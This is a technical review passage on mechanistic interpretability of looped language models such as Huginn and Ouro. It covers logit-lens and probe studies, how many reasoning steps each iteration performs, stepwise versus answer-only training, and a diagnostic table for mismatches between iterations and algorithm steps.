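The lens result has several weaknesses. Lu and colleagues did not train probes or patch states, and they name patching as future work. In the node-walk models, probes often found steps that the logit lens missed, so the lens may have missed steps here too.

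They also decoded only the last token. In the models of Kohli and colleagues, the intermediate entity appeared at an earlier token than the answer. Huginn may likewise compute 2 × 3 at the 3 or the plus sign and retrieve the result later.

The comparison token was "the", which any digit will outrank once the model is predicting a number. A digit with no role in the problem would have been a better control. If an unrelated 4 rises as quickly as the 6, the 6 is probably rising because it is a digit and not because the model has multiplied 2 by 3. Overall accuracy was only 19%, so some of the 67 correct answers could be correct by chance.

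Tristan von Busch reproduced the differences between lenses in a five-week project in early 2026. Von Busch also found that decoded answers changed from wrong to right over the iterations, on both arithmetic and logic questions. This suggests that Huginn refines its answers, but it would be evidence of a step-by-step algorithm only if the early wrong answers were intermediate results. For 2 × 3 + 1, a change from 6 to 7 would be such evidence, because 6 is the result of 2 × 3.

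### Each iteration as a complete pass

Blayney and Arroyo compared the layers inside the loop with those of ordinary language models. They studied the looped models Huginn, Ouro 1.4B, and Parcae, as well as a Llama model that other researchers had converted into a looped one.

A block can reach a fixed point while its layers keep changing the state. Suppose it has three layers, B₁, B₂ and B₃, and returns the state x to itself:

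B₃(B₂(B₁(x))) = x.

Let y = B₁(x) be the state after the first layer. Applying B₁ to both sides gives

B₁(B₃(B₂(y))) = y.

So the state after the first layer is y in every later iteration. The same argument works for the other layers, which means the state moves through the same points in each iteration. On 256 GSM8K examples, Huginn, the converted Llama and Parcae quickly settled into a repeating path like this, but Ouro kept drifting.

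The team then measured how widely each layer spreads its attention. Their mixing score is 0 when a token attends to only one token and 1 when it attends equally to every token it can see. In ordinary transformers, this score follows a characteristic pattern from the first layer to the last. The looped models repeated a pattern of scores in every iteration. The table shows how closely this pattern, together with any opening and closing layers, matched the pattern in an ordinary model.

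| Looped model | Correlation with an ordinary model |
|---|---|
| Converted Llama | 0.89 |
| Parcae | 0.81 |
| Ouro 1.4B | 0.47 |
| Huginn | −0.24 |

The converted Llama probably inherited its pattern from the original model. Parcae and Ouro are better evidence because they were trained from scratch with a loop. In these models, an iteration looks more like a full pass through an ordinary language model than like a single operation. Huginn doesn't show this pattern, which Blayney and Arroyo attribute to the normalisation after each of its layers.

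Ouro also repeats the last stage of an ordinary model, which turns the state into a prediction. On multiple-choice science questions, the logit lens became more accurate towards the end of each iteration. In later iterations, its accuracy first fell and then recovered, as the early layers changed the state out of its output format and the late layers changed it back. A tester who decoded the state halfway through one of these iterations might wrongly think the model had lost the answer.

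Repeated stages are weak evidence of a repeated step, since attention also repeats in a model that has already finished. The mixing score can't distinguish these cases because it measures how widely attention spreads, not where it goes. A node-walk model that put all its attention on a different arrow in each iteration would have the same score in every iteration.

Blayney and Arroyo also tested what makes a loop stable. In Parcae, the update is

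h(t+1) = A·h(t) + B·e + R(h(t), e),

where A controls how much of the old state carries over directly, B·e supplies the encoded input and R contains the attention and feed-forward parts. The team trained small versions with a single number ρ in place of A. Training used eight iterations on average and never more than 16. With ρ = 0.25, the model predicted text about equally well all the way to 128 iterations. With ρ = 1, its predictions became worse outside the range it had trained on.

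The stable setting makes it harder for a model to remember intermediate results. With ρ = 0.25, only about 0.1% of a value remains after five iterations of direct carry-over, so the attention and feed-forward parts have to keep writing it back. Blayney and Arroyo leave open whether stability helps or restricts reasoning.

### When the predicted token stops changing

In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026), Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues compared eight models. They had each model generate answers and recorded its most likely token after every iteration. They call a token decided at the first iteration after which this choice never changes, which is its convergence time.

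The next table combines their results with the number of layers a token passes through in one iteration, including any opening and closing layers. Rec-OLMo and LoopUS are ordinary models that researchers converted into looped ones.

| Model | Layers, with one iteration | Answer tokens decided |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro, four versions | 24 or 48 | 76–89% at iteration 1 |
| Parcae | 24 | 76–89% at iteration 1 |
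| Rec-OLMo | 14 | 76–89% at iteration 1 |
| LoopUS | 28 | 33% at iteration 1, 96% by iteration 2 |
| Huginn | 8 | 33% at iteration 1, 90% by iterations 8 to 11 |

Huginn is the only model whose prediction settles gradually, but this may be because its block is small. By iterations 8 to 11, a token has passed through 36 to 48 layers, which is comparable to one or two iterations of Ouro 1.4B. The number of layers doesn't fully explain the difference, since Rec-OLMo's prediction settles early with only 14 layers, perhaps because it started from a finished language model, and LoopUS's settles late with 28.

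In the six models whose output token settles early, 73–88% of the change in the output probabilities came after the token was final. For most of the loop, these models increased the probability of a token that was already selected. Ouro's exit gate signaled a stop more than three iterations after the token was final.

This does not rule out that the model can take a new step in every iteration, because it would not need to do so here. Most tokens in an answer need very little computation, such as the end of a word or the next part of a common phrase. Written reasoning makes even the numbers easier. After "2 × 3 = 6, so 6 + 1 =", the model only has to do one addition, because the 6 is already in the text.

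The few tokens that change can also decide whether an answer is right. In a 1,000-token solution with 85% of tokens decided at iteration 1, 150 would still change later, and one wrong digit can ruin the result. The scores Zhu and colleagues report for Ouro show how much the later iterations matter. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, for the 1.4B base model, and on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, for the 2.6B "Thinking" version, which had extra training on reasoning.

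| Iterations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B, MMLU | 41.2 | 60.4 | 66.7 | 67.5 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 65.3 | 64.5 |
| Ouro 2.6B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 19.0 | 68.6 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.2 | 57.6 | 39.3 |

Olszowiec and colleagues found a similar peak with a different measure. They tested how well each iteration predicted the next token of the prompt, where the right answer is known. The 2.6B base model did best at iteration 4, its training depth, and the 1.4B base model at iteration 3 or 4. By iteration 6, the smaller model's accuracy on maths prompts had fallen from 0.605 to 0.580. The Thinking versions mostly did best at iteration 1 or 2, even though they need more iterations to solve problems, so how well a model predicts the wording of a question is evidently a poor guide to how it answers the question.

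Huginn improved from 0.454 to 0.620 on the same maths prompts, with most of the gain by iteration 10, and then stayed level. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that looped language models typically peak at some number of iterations and then get much worse, so Huginn's plateau may be unusual.

Olszowiec and colleagues conclude that Ouro has learned a fixed pipeline of four stages rather than a process that keeps improving. A peak at the training depth fits this account, but it also fits a model that repeats one step and never learned to stop, as in a node walk that continues past its last node. Their data on attention heads, the parts of a layer that each compute their own attention pattern, don't particularly support a pipeline. Each head in the last layer of the block kept much the same role in every iteration,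 whereas heads in a pipeline might be expected to do different jobs at different stages.

If each iteration were a step in solving the problem, harder problems should take more iterations. On competition maths problems, the number of times the top token changed differed by less than 0.08 per token between the easiest and hardest levels. The exception was Huginn on arithmetic, where the average rose from 1.3 changes to 1.7 as the numbers grew from one digit to three. This could mean that Huginn needs more iterations for longer sums, or that it is less certain about them.

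One result suggests that Ouro 1.4B retrieves an answer from its prompt only after the first iteration has processed the question. Olszowiec and colleagues gave the models prompts that stated the answer to a question before asking it, and measured how much attention the last token paid to that answer. At iteration 1, no model paid the answer more attention than it would get if attention were spread evenly. By iteration 3, Ouro 1.4B had increased its attention to the answer sixteenfold, to about twice the even share. Patching the state at the answer's position before and after that increase would show whether Ouro uses what it retrieves.

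### Predicting whether an answer will be right

Some probes test whether the model is on course for a correct answer, rather than testing for an intermediate result. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) trained linear probes on a version of Ouro 2.6B as it worked through short logic problems. Each problem consists of some facts and rules, and a statement to classify as true, false or unknown.

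The probes read the states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. When comparing an answer that turned out right with one that turned out wrong, the probes scored the right one higher 75.8% of the time. The model's confidence in the tokens it wrote was higher for the right answer 51.5% of the time, barely better than chance.

Much of this advantage could come from recognising hard questions. On a second set of problems, confidence and simple facts about the question, such as the length of the proof, did about as well as the hidden states (68.1% against 68.3%). To rule out difficulty, Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same question. The probe still favoured the right answer in 74% of 73 pairs, but a simple classifier given only the words did about as well (75%), so the hidden states may add little to the text. The result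 also didn't hold clearly on maths problems or on another version of Ouro.

In a separate experiment, Kirin trained probes to pick the best of several finished answers and applied them to layer 8 in each iteration. Accuracy rose from 40% in the first iteration to 56% in the second and 63% in the third, with chance at 28%. A probe trained on the last iteration was nearly as accurate on the first iteration as a probe trained on the first, which suggests that Ouro stores information about which answer is best in a similar form throughout the loop.

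Chen, Liu and Shao (2026) found the opposite trend in *Loop as a Bridge*. Their probes classified another model's maths answers as correct or incorrect, and became slightly less accurate with more iterations of Ouro. The two studies used different answers and probed different layers, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that the trend depends on what the probe classifies and which layer it reads.

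Neither trend is evidence that Ouro takes one step per iteration. Correctness is a property of the whole answer, and no reference algorithm specifies that it should appear after iteration 2 rather than iteration 3. A model's estimate that an answer is right could rise over the iterations without the model computing any intermediate results in order. Kirin also found that probes can rank answers in an ordinary language model, so the signal doesn't require a loop. Attempts to steer Ouro with this signal did not improve its answers.

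The logic problems would nevertheless suit a direct test, because each proof consists of two to four rule applications with known conclusions. If the rules lead from "the valve is open" to "the pump runs" and then to "the tank fills", a tester could ask the model for an immediate answer and train a separate probe for each conclusion. If the model applies one rule per iteration, the conclusion about the pump should become readable one iteration before the conclusion about the tank. Patching in the opposite conclusion about the pump should then change the model's answer about the tank.

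## Why iterations and steps rarely match one to one

The looped models described so far take half a step, two steps, or four steps per iteration, and some finish before the loop ends and take no further steps. The simplest explanation is that their training never required one step per iteration. Answer-only training scores only the state at the end of the loop, and many sequences of intermediate states lead to the same final state.

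### One answer, many schedules

Consider an eight-step walk in a model with eight iterations. If d(t) is the number of steps that iteration t adds, the model answers correctly whenever

d(1) + d(2) + … + d(8) = 8.

Even if every d(t) is a whole number and the walk never goes backwards, 6,435 schedules satisfy this equation. One takes a single step in every iteration, and another takes two steps in each of the first four and then none. All of them give the same loss, as does a model whose state is unrecognisable until the last iteration.

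Sharing weights doesn't fix the number of steps per iteration, because the shared block F can act differently on different states. Suppose the state holds the current node and a number k, and F replaces the node with the one k steps along the arrows. With the same weights, F takes one step when k = 1, two when k = 2 and none when k = 0.

This argument shows that the loss allows more than one schedule, but not which one a model will learn. Some schedules are easier to learn than others, and in the running-product models the speed followed the training budget quite closely.

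### Walks at several speeds

In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang tested the argument on ten-node graphs. Their models repeat a two-layer block six or eight times. The questions require walks of one to eight steps, and training scores only the answer after the last iteration, regardless of the walk's length.

The team asked trained models 5,120 eight-step questions, applied the output layer after every iteration, and recorded which node along the walk was the most common output. The table shows how far this node advanced at each iteration in the twelve models with eight iterations. A dash marks a tie.

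| Seeds | Nodes advanced in iterations 2 to 8 |
|---|---|
| Five | 1 throughout |
| Two | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| One | 2, 0, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| One | 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| One | 1, 1, –, –, 1, 1, 0 |
| One | 0, 0, 1, 0, 7, 0, 0 |
| One | 1, 0, 0, 8, 7, 1, 0 |

Five seeds match the claim of one step per iteration. The two seeds in the second row end on the eighth node and advance eight nodes after iteration 1, so their output at iteration 1 must still have been the start node. They used one iteration for setup, took eight steps in the next four, and then stayed on the eighth node for three. These two models differ from the first five only in their seed.

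The larger jumps are ambiguous, because moving seven nodes forward on a ten-node cycle ends at the same node as moving three back. The table shows the most common output across all questions, so individual walks can differ from it.

Of the five models with six iterations, three advanced 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 steps. Another advanced 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 steps, so its speed changed partway through the loop even though its weights stayed the same.

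### Choosing the step from outside

Wu and colleagues used this last model to test whether the state entering an iteration determines how many steps the block takes. They froze its weights and ran it for six iterations on an eight-step question, whose correct answer we can call u. They then inserted a linear map, J, before a seventh iteration:

h(7) = F(J(h(6))).

They trained one version of J to make the model output the node after u, and another to make it output the node two steps after u. J changes each token's vector separately, so it can't look up an arrow elsewhere in the prompt, and F still has to do that.

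| Map before iteration 7 | Target | Accuracy on new graphs |
|---|---|---|
| None | One step past u | 48.2% |
| One-step map | One step past u | 99.6% |
| Two-step map | Two steps past u | 98.2% |

The same frozen block can take one step or two from the same h(6), depending on how J changes the state. Without a map, the model continued past u about half the time, so it had only partly learned to stop.

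To test whether J had stored the answer itself, the team applied two maps in succession, with an iteration after each. The output gave the right node 0.66% of the time when read immediately after the second map, before the block ran, and 78.9% of the time after the block ran.

The experiment shows that the state can select the operation. It is weaker evidence about how the model sets its own speed, because the researchers added J and trained it for this purpose.

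### What attention contributes

The patching test described earlier showed that copying only which positions a layer attends to, and not the contents it retrieves there, can redirect a step. Wu and colleagues used the same method to find out how J works. They ran the same question with and without a map, then copied the attention pattern of the block's second layer from one run to the other without changing the contents.

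| Pattern copied from | Into | Answer counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run with one-step map | Run without a map | One step past u | 39.2% | 61.6% |
| Run without a map | Run with one-step map | One step past u | 99.7% | 68.1% |
| Run with two-step map | Run with one-step map | Two steps past u | 0.1% | 65.9% |
| Run with one-step map | Run with two-step map | One step past u | 0.5% | 78.5% |

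The first two patches changed only the answer position and account for 22 and 32 of the 60 percentage points that J adds. The last two changed every position and switched most of the answers. Much of J's effect therefore passes through attention, but something else in the state also contributes. The figures are averages over three models that the team chose because the models' own walks included both one-node and two-node moves, so other seeds might respond differently.

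The team also fine-tuned Ouro 2.6B on prompts in which ten people pass a letter around, such as "Alice passes the letter to Bob". Using four iterations, the model learned to name who held the letter after one to four passes. The team then froze the model and trained a map, inserted before iterations 2, 3 and 4, on requests for up to eight passes.

Ouro answered none of 256 requests for eight passes correctly without the map and 251 with it. Copying only the fourth-iteration attention patterns of 16 heads from the run with the map into the run without it gave 248 correct answers. Copying the contents instead, or the patterns of other heads, or patterns from the second iteration gave no correct answers.

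This result is probably better evidence of where the model tracks its position in the sequence of passes than of how it determines the number of passes it follows per iteration. By the fourth iteration, the run with the map may already have computed who holds the letter after seven passes, and its attention would then point to the sentence about the eighth. Copying that pattern would also copy the outcome of the first seven passes. A related test supports this interpretation. When two prompts shared the first seven passes but differed in the eighth, copying the pattern made Ouro answer with the eighth pass from its own prompt in 71% of cases.

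### Control fades with reuse

If J simply set a speed, the researchers could apply it before every further iteration and the walk would continue. In practice it soon broke down:

| Times applied | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step map | 99.6% | 93.6% | 57.9% | 20.5% | 9.7% |
| Two-step map | 98.0% | 68.1% | 23.4% | 10.8% | 10.6% |

A random guess among ten nodes would be right 10% of the time. Each map was trained on states that the model reached by itself. The states that follow a map are apparently different enough to cause errors, which then build up. Maps trained for repeated use stayed accurate for more iterations, but their accuracy still dropped eventually. In twelve models of eight-node graphs, maps trained over 16 iterations were right 97.4% of the time in iterations 9 to 16 and 35.1% of the time in iterations 17 to 32.

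The reuse experiments also give good evidence that J selects operations the block has already learned. The next table compares each six-iteration model's own walk with its accuracy after two maps of the same kind.

| Nodes advanced in iterations 2 to 6 of the model's own walk | One-step map twice | Two-step map twice |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 22.8% | 97.8% |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 17.7% | 84.6% |
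| 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 19.8% | 91.7% |
| 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 93.6% | 68.0% |
| 2, 8, 0, 7, 1 | 83.2% | 28.8% |

The three models that normally move two nodes at a time could repeat a two-step move but not a one-step move. If J were adding a new operation of its own, we would not expect its success to match the model's normal behavior so closely. However, five models are a small sample, and the last model's walk is hard to interpret.

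### Supervising every iteration

If the mismatch arises because training ignores the intermediate states, scoring those states should remove it. Wu and colleagues trained five pairs of eight-iteration models to test this. Both models in a pair started from the same weights and saw the same eight-step questions. One had answer-only training. For the other, the loss was

ℓ(8) + (ℓ(1) + ℓ(2) + … + ℓ(7))/7,

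where ℓ(t) is the error in predicting the t-th node of the walk after iteration t.

The models with this stepwise loss learned to take one step per iteration, but they didn't learn to stop. In a ninth iteration they moved on to the next node every time, while the answer-only models always stayed on the answer. The team then fitted maps to both kinds of model and ran them for one more iteration:

| Training | Stay at the answer | Move one step | Move two steps |
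|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 100% | 66.5% | 50.5% |
| Stepwise | 100% | 100% | 13.2% |

Stepwise training made the one-step move completely reliable but made the two-step move harder to obtain. So a model that follows the reference algorithm exactly may be worse at compressing it into fewer iterations.

Ouro showed a similar trade-off on another task, in which each step deletes the leftmost adjacent pair of opposites. In "hot near far cold", the first step deletes "near far" and the second deletes "hot cold". A stepwise version learned one deletion per iteration, whereas an answer-only version got 255 of 256 requests for up to four deletions right by its third iteration. With a map, the answer-only version then found deletions 5 to 8 within four iterations 98.0% of the time, against 7.8% for the stepwise version. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the stepwise version was trained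 only on requests for four deletions and so never had to adjust to the request.

Written calculations provide ready-made targets for stepwise training. In *Enhancing Auto-regressive Chain-of-Thought through Loop-Aligned Reasoning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained a looped model to output the next line of a calculation after each iteration. For 3 × 2 + 6 ÷ 3, the targets are 6 + 6 ÷ 3, then 6 + 2, then 8. They gave the model as many iterations as the problem had operations. The trained model then wrote out solutions to longer problems than it had been trained on, and the team used these solutions to improve an ordinary language model. This method requires a known solution that divides neatly into steps, which most text doesn't have.

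### Supervision that comes from the lengths

Training can also set the schedule without intermediate targets. Zhou and colleagues train models to simulate small state machines that read a string of inputs. The models run for as many iterations as there are inputs, and in the simplest version, the loss covers only the last position.

However, training includes strings of every length from 1 to 32, and each position can attend only to earlier inputs and the machine's rules. The computation at position 5 is therefore the same in a string of 32 inputs as in a string of five. In the string of five, position 5 is the last position, and the loss scores it after iteration 5. Across all the lengths, training scores each position k after iteration k.

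In these models, iterations and steps match one to one, since each position first becomes correct at or near its own iteration. To test whether the rest of the computation depends on these intermediate states, the team copied the state at position 8 after iteration 8 from a run on a different string into the original run. If the model works from that state, it should continue as the machine would from the copied value. It did so at all 24 later positions, in all 237 test pairs, in each of ten models. This is the strongest evidence of one step per iteration from any experiment on a looped transformer.

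The same reasoning explains part of the speed rule for running products. If training runs n/2 iterations for every length n, the frontier has to reach position n by iteration n/2, so it must move at least two positions per iteration. This reasoning doesn't explain why the frontier moves no faster. For their walks, Wu and colleagues scored every length after the same iteration during training, which put no such constraint on the intermediate states.

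### When imposed steps fail

Zhang and colleagues tried to impose the order of steps by hiding input i until iteration i. This worked on parity, even for strings four times as long as those in training. It failed on products of permutations in both A5 and S5, even when the loss scored the products of all the revealed inputs after every iteration.

With the whole input visible, 8 of 22 seeds had learned A5. At that rate, three seeds would all fail about a quarter of the time, so the strength of the A5 result depends on how many seeds the team tried. For S5, the obstacle was learning the composition table, and hiding inputs doesn't make the table easier to learn. Early training on pairs had solved this problem, but the team didn't combine it with hidden inputs.

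Earlier research on neural algorithmic reasoning, which trains networks to imitate textbook algorithms, had related difficulties. These networks apply a shared processor repeatedly, much like a looped model. CLRS, a common benchmark, covers 30 algorithms and provides each algorithm's intermediate states, called hints, as optional training targets.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, examined networks trained on insertion sort, which puts one number at a time into its place. On lists of 64 numbers, a network trained without hints reached almost all of its final outputs within the first few iterations. This is possible because the answer is given as a pointer from each number to the one before it in sorted order, and the network can search for all of these predecessors at the same time.

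Training with hints restored some of the sequential order. But the network's hint predictions agreed poorly with its final output, as if it had learned the hints as a separate task. A network can thus predict the right step at each iteration without using those predictions to compute its answer. Hints don't reliably improve accuracy either. On the same benchmark, *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (2022) found that hints mostly lowered accuracy on inputs unlike the training data.

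More recent methods keep the reference steps but relax their timing. *TraceViT* (2026) trains a looped model on visual puzzles whose solutions are chains of intermediate pictures. The iterations have to follow the chain in order and end at the right picture, but the model can use more iterations on some steps than on others, because some steps need more computation.

*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) matches steps to positions instead of iterations. The model adds a block of blank positions for each line of a written solution and refines all the blocks together over several iterations. The loss compares each block with its line only after the last iteration. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, this came within one percentage point of written reasoning on GSM8K and cut the time spent on reasoning by a factor of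 2.5. The output layer recovered most of the written steps from the final state. The training did not require line 2 to appear after iteration 2, which is where a tester who assumed one step per iteration would look for it.

Training with a loss at every iteration still leaves parts of the state unconstrained. *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* (2026) gives the length of the state vector as an example. The final normalisation rescales the vector before the output layer, so (3, 4) and (30, 40) produce the same output and practically the same loss. In models trained this way, the length drifted by orders of magnitude. This can affect the computation, because adding an update of length 1 turns a vector of length 5 by up to about 11 degrees but a vector of length 50 by only about 1 degree. If the block's updates stay the same size while the state grows, later iterations will change the state's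 direction less and less, even though every output so far was right.

### Correct results that later iterations overwrite

A model can also compute the right value at the right iteration and then lose it. The answer-only models of Zhou and colleagues got the last position right in every 32-input string after iteration 32. One iteration later their accuracy was 61%, and after iteration 64 it was 22%. They lost the earlier positions even sooner. Each position was right when the model computed it, but after iteration 32 no string had all 32 positions right. A tester who decoded every position only at the end of the loop would have missed an almost perfect step-by-step computation.

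How well a model keeps its results depends on which positions the loss is computed on. Computing it on one randomly chosen position in each string, instead of the last, raised accuracy on the final position after iteration 64 to 99.8%. If the loss is computed on position 5 after iteration 32, the model has to keep that result readable for 27 iterations. Varying the number of extra training iterations between zero and eight also helped, giving 86% accuracy after iteration 64, compared with 30% when there were always four.

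The same problem affects models that solve harder puzzles. In *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) ran TRM, a small recurrent reasoning model, on difficult Sudokus for 72 updates, each passing through 26 layers. Its accuracy peaked at 62.2% after 18 updates and fell to 58.1% by the end. Of the empty cells it had filled correctly by update 36, it later changed 20.9% to a wrong digit at least once. Of the puzzles it had solved completely, 19.7% were no longer solved 36 updates later.

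A search that tries a digit and backs up when it meets a contradiction will also erase some correct digits, and TRM later restored many of the ones it lost, so the overwritten cells alone don't prove that anything went wrong. The lost solutions are better evidence of a problem, since a search that has reached a complete and correct grid doesn't need to change it.

Li and colleagues blame the way TRM passes on its state, in which each new output completely replaces the old one. In their alternative, the block's output z(t) is only a proposal:

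h(t) = h(t−1) + γ(t)·(z(t) − h(t−1)).

The number γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and depends on a learned score for the proposal. TRM in effect always uses γ = 1. In the same comparison, the model with the new rule changed only 2.4% of correct cells to a wrong digit and kept every solution.

*Rectifying Latent Dynamics inside Looped Transformers* (2026) suggests why a full replacement causes trouble. Once a token's state is right, every layer in the block would have to detect this and leave the state unchanged. No layer does this perfectly, and the small errors accumulate.

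### Diagnosing a mismatch

When the decoded values don't line up with the iterations, it helps to vary the number of steps, n, and record the iteration at which the answer settles. For a model that works at a steady pace,

settling iteration = s + n/v,

where s is the number of setup iterations and v is the number of steps per iteration. A model with s = 1 and v = 2 would settle at iterations 2, 3, 4 and 5 on walks of two, four, six and eight steps. The slope gives the speed, the point where the line would meet n = 0 gives the setup, and any iterations left over are idle. A model that doubles its jumps would give a curve instead, settling at iterations 1, 2 and 3 on walks of two, four and eight steps.

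A value can stay readable across iterations for different reasons. Wang and Reid found that a concept Huginn had computed by its second or third iteration remained readable through all 16. The injected input, not the state that the loop carries forward, kept it readable. Ouro has no input injection, and each iteration destroyed the concept and derived it again. A probe would find the concept after every iteration in both models.

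More than one cause can occur in the same run, as in the two seeds that combined setup, double steps and idling. It makes sense to rule out a poor readout and an unusual seed first, since either can be mistaken for the other causes in the table.

| Cause | Sign | Test that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Several steps per iteration | Two or more reference states become readable, in order, during one iteration | Decode after every layer and vary the number of steps. The settling iteration rises in a straight line, by less than one iteration per step. |
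| Idle iterations | The answer settles before the loop ends and no new reference state appears | Give the model longer problems within the same budget. The answer settles later and uses up the spare iterations. |
| A setup iteration | No step is readable after the first iteration, but later steps arrive at a steady pace | Vary the number of steps. The whole line shifts up by one iteration and its slope stays the same. |
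| Another algorithm | Values appear that the reference algorithm never computes, or its values appear in the wrong order | Write down the other algorithm's states, then change a value for which the two algorithms predict different final answers. |
| Old values still decodable | A probe finds two or more successive reference states at once | Replace only the older value, in every remaining iteration if the model can rebuild it. The answer stays the same if the model has finished with that value. |
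| An unsuitable readout | One readout shows the steps and another doesn't, or answers are right but no steps are readable | Patch the whole state from a run with a different start. If the answer follows the patch, the state holds information that the readout missed, so try other positions, layers and probes. |
| Differences between seeds | The steps are clear in one run and missing in another with the same settings | Repeat the same measurements on several seeds and report each one separately. An average could show a speed that no single model has. |
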